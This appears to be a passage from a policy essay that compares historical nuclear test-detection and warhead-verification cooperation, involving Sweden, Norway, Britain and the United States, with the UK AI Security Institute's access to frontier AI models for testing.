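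Sweden's later formal role was modest. It hosts one of the system's stations, at Hagfors, as many other countries do. The treaty's staff collect and analyse the data, but each member state judges for itself whether somebody has broken the ban, so Sweden's judgement has no special legal weight. Its influence lasted through its people and equipment. Dahlman headed the working group on verification at the treaty's preparatory commission until 2006, according to the Asan Institute, and the system uses a Swedish device that detects radioactive gas from explosions.

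The treaty still isn't in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. But the stations work anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea had never signed the treaty. Monitoring can continue despite major political failures if it doesn't need the consent of the country being monitored.

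Sweden isn't a perfect example of expertise without possession. Jonter, a historian who studied the archives of Sweden's defence research establishment, describes earlier Swedish plans for nuclear weapons. Israelsson and Dahlman worked at the same establishment, so Sweden's knowledge of nuclear testing may have owed something to those plans. But seismic monitoring doesn't require nuclear weapons, and Norway became a leader in it without having any either.

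Norway's experience also shows that independent data can depend on foreign money. The United States paid for a large array there because Norwegian rock carried signals from Soviet tests well. In 1976 the Americans cut the array from 22 groups of instruments to seven when their priorities changed. This reduced what Norway could detect, but the United States couldn't stop the signals from arriving. Norwegian scientists responded to the cut by developing a much smaller type of array, again with American funding, and it became a model for stations elsewhere.

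### Norway and the dismantling of warheads

To check whether a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead, inspectors have to go into the building where the work happens, because seismometers can't detect it. The warhead's owner will worry that the inspectors might learn how to make one. In 2005 Britain offered to work with other countries on this problem, and it began joint research with Norway in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) calls the UK-Norway Initiative the first collaboration of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without.

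The two countries practised with invented states and swapped their real roles. Norway played Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, which didn't. In December 2008 the British team visited Torland's mock facilities and negotiated what it would be allowed to see. In June 2009 it returned to follow the dismantling of an imaginary warhead. In 2010 Britain played the nuclear state, according to a presentation on the website of JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency. Because each team played both parts, it had to deal with the other's worries.

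The inspectors needed to confirm that a sealed container held what the host said it did. A radiation detector can help, but its full readings might reveal the weapon's design. The partners therefore built an information barrier, a device that processes the readings and shows only an agreed, unclassified result, such as yes or no. The host must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show a yes. Britain and Norway designed two prototypes together so that neither side had to trust equipment that only the other understood. The UK government (2010) reported that the prototypes had their first field test in the 2009 exercise.

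This was useful work, and it resembles what Britain would need to do to build AI verification tools that America and China would accept. But the exercises gave Norway no power over real warheads. No agreement required Britain to let Norwegians watch it dismantle one, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what Norway could learn. The partners also started with the task they thought was easiest, following one warhead. Confirming that a country had no secret stockpile would be much harder.

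Britain could also get much of the technical help elsewhere. It worked with the United States on warhead verification from 2000 to 2015, according to the US Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). Only a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could show whether such countries would trust the result, but many other countries could do this too. The Netherlands, Poland, Australia and Sweden helped to chair working groups in the later International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), according to its *Phase I Summary Report*.

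The work has been slow to gain a formal place in diplomacy. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), VERTIC, a London charity that studies verification, proposed a group of scientific experts on nuclear disarmament modelled on the GSE. VERTIC's newsletter, *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control* (2025), reported that in July 2025 the United Nations was still collecting governments' views on whether to set up such a group.

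### How Britain lost American nuclear secrets and got them back

British scientists made major contributions to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In August 1946 President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which barred American officials from exchanging information with other countries even about industrial uses of atomic energy. The ban was to last until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards against atomic weapons worked. An American who gave restricted data to another country to help that country could go to prison for up to 20 years.

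Britain had relied on wartime agreements between leaders. When it sent Washington a photocopy of one, American officials, including former Manhattan Project director Leslie Groves, questioned whether it was genuine, according to the UK Defence Journal. Britain's past help gave it little leverage by then, because the Americans already had the results. AISI has a similar problem. Once a developer has fixed the weaknesses AISI found, it keeps the benefit, so it will cooperate again only if it expects AISI to find more.

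Some cooperation returned in 1948, but Britain got it mainly through its claim on uranium. The United States received all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and in return agreed to work with Britain on nine fairly limited subjects.

Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. In 1954 Congress let the US government share what allies needed to plan their defence and train their forces, but not how to design a weapon. Britain tested its first hydrogen devices in the spring of 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made the US government much keener to pool scientific work with its allies. The same month, President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed to seek closer nuclear cooperation.

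In 1958, Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs, but only with a country that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Only Britain met that test, according to Lowry (2018). Eisenhower signed the amendment, which is still in the US Code, on 2 July, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

A country with brilliant nuclear scientists but no weapons programme therefore couldn't have qualified. Britain's own bomb also removed the best argument for secrecy, since the Americans could no longer keep Britain from becoming a nuclear power and could only make its weapons programme more expensive.

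But possession alone didn't secure cooperation. Britain had the bomb for almost six years before it regained full cooperation. France, another American ally, tested a bomb in 1960 but didn't get a similar agreement. The 1958 law also required a partner to contribute substantially to the common defence, and the president had to approve what the United States shared. In *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, Vance (1958) reported on the first exchange that August and said he would soon need the president's approval for the next.

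Expertise mattered more once the talks began. At the second meeting, in September 1958, American officials judged that Britain's two-stage hydrogen devices matched what the United States had known in about 1954 or 1955, but they also found several British developments that might improve American weapons. Much of Britain's skill came from building and testing weapons, which makes it hard to separate expertise from possession.

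The agreement didn't guarantee a steady flow of information. *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), the text published by the British government, lets each country decide whether sharing would be good for its own security. Britain still had its bombs and its treaty when it stopped testing weapons for several years in the 1960s, but the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters", according to a 1987 British memo quoted in *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024). The memo concluded that the exchange depended heavily on whether the Americans thought Britain credible. However, the political relationship may have mattered as much as the tests.

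### Comparing the cases

| Case | Independent data | Ease of replacement | Role in a treaty | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and test detection | Yes, from its own stations | Fairly easy technically, harder politically | The same as other members | Chaired the GSE for 20 years and still hosts a station |
| Norway and warhead checks | None on real warheads | Easy, since other non-nuclear countries could help | None | Joint research from 2007, later in larger groups |
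| Britain before the 1946 Act | Little, since the main work was in America | Easy once the Americans had its results | None, only wartime agreements | About three years |
| Britain after 1958 | Yes, from its own weapons programme | Hard, since no other ally qualified at first | Yes, but each side decides what to share | 68 years so far, with much less cooperation in the 1960s |

Sweden and Britain after 1958 kept their roles longest, and both had data that nobody else could cut off. A treaty seems to have mattered less, since the GSE worked for 20 years without one in force and the 1958 agreement didn't prevent the lean years of the 1960s. But four cases can't prove much, and Britain's alliance with America and Sweden's position outside both Cold War blocs probably also helped.

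AISI's position is most like Sweden's when it tests open-weight models, which it can do without permission. But Sweden recorded explosions as they happened, while the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months. Seismologists also only needed to know whether, where and roughly how strongly a bomb had exploded, not how it worked. AISI wants to know what a model can do, and a developer can keep a model in its data centre without outsiders seeing any sign of its abilities.

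The closest AI equivalent of a seismometer would be a way to detect large training runs from outside, for instance by how much electricity they use. It would be less reliable than a seismometer, since ordinary data centres use a lot of electricity too. It also wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous. But Britain could use it without an American company's help.

When AISI tests unreleased American models, its position is more like Norway's in the warhead exercises. It can do valuable work, but the company that owns the model decides what it sees and can find other testers. AISI's findings have changed products, and its links with intelligence agencies probably make it harder to replace than Norway was. But it has no right to inspect the next model, just as Norway had no right to inspect a warhead.

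Britain would find it difficult to copy Sweden's path into diplomacy, because both blocs could accept a Swedish chairman but China may not accept a British one. Norway is a better model. It belonged to NATO and relied on American money for its array, yet Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was the GSE's scientific secretary for all 20 years. He turned papers from individual experts into reports that the whole group could accept. AISI has done similar work for the network of institutes, so Britain could ask for the secretary's job in a new technical group and support a chair from a country that both America and China trust.

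### Models change faster than weapons

The rock under Hagfors is much the same as it was in 1969, so Sweden's early work kept its value for decades. The GSE spent 18 years preparing before negotiations began, and its 1978 design was still useful when they did. But if AISI had designed tests in 2024 and saved them until governments were ready to negotiate, the tests might already be too easy. Even Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, no longer stops the best models.

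Britain would therefore gain little if an agreement named a particular AISI test. It would do better to get a standing group with the power to replace tests as models improve. Governments gave the GSE long mandates and let it choose its own leaders, whereas AISI's post as coordinator of the network may last only a year.

Some people may take the lesson of 1958 to be that Britain needs its own frontier model, but the speed of AI also makes that lesson hard to apply. A bomb that is four years behind the best can still destroy a city, while a model four years behind would be nearly worthless to American companies. Even a British model that was six months behind would offer them little that they couldn't learn from open-weight models. To have something to trade, Britain would need to be near the frontier or have found a method the Americans lacked, and then it would have to keep up.

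A British model could still make AISI better at its job. Its developer could let AISI's staff watch the whole training process, which American developers don't. This might help the staff design better tests, even if the model were some way behind the leading ones. But it wouldn't give Britain the kind of bargaining power that its bomb did.

### Private owners

In 1946 the US government controlled the nuclear secrets and could cut off Britain's access by law. In 2026 private companies own the frontier models, which gives Britain a possible ally it lacked in 1946. If OpenAI or Anthropic values AISI's work, it can lobby Washington to allow that work. But a company can also stop cooperating even when Washington doesn't object. And a promise from the American government wouldn't by itself give AISI access to a model, because the government would still have to persuade or compel the company that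 owned it.

Informal control also seems easier to reverse than legal control. The 1946 Act kept Britain away from American weapon designs for more than eleven years, while AISI lost early access for an estimated 40 days in 2026. In the 1950s, even a president who wanted to help Britain had to persuade Congress first. An American law against showing unreleased models to foreign governments could therefore do much longer-lasting damage than the White House's request did.

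If Congress did consider such a law, Britain could ask for an exception like the one it got in 1958. The exception might let companies share models with any allied institute that had proved its skill at testing and could keep the models secure. AISI should meet the first condition easily. It might have more trouble with the second after its accident in July, and American officials would decide whether it had met it.
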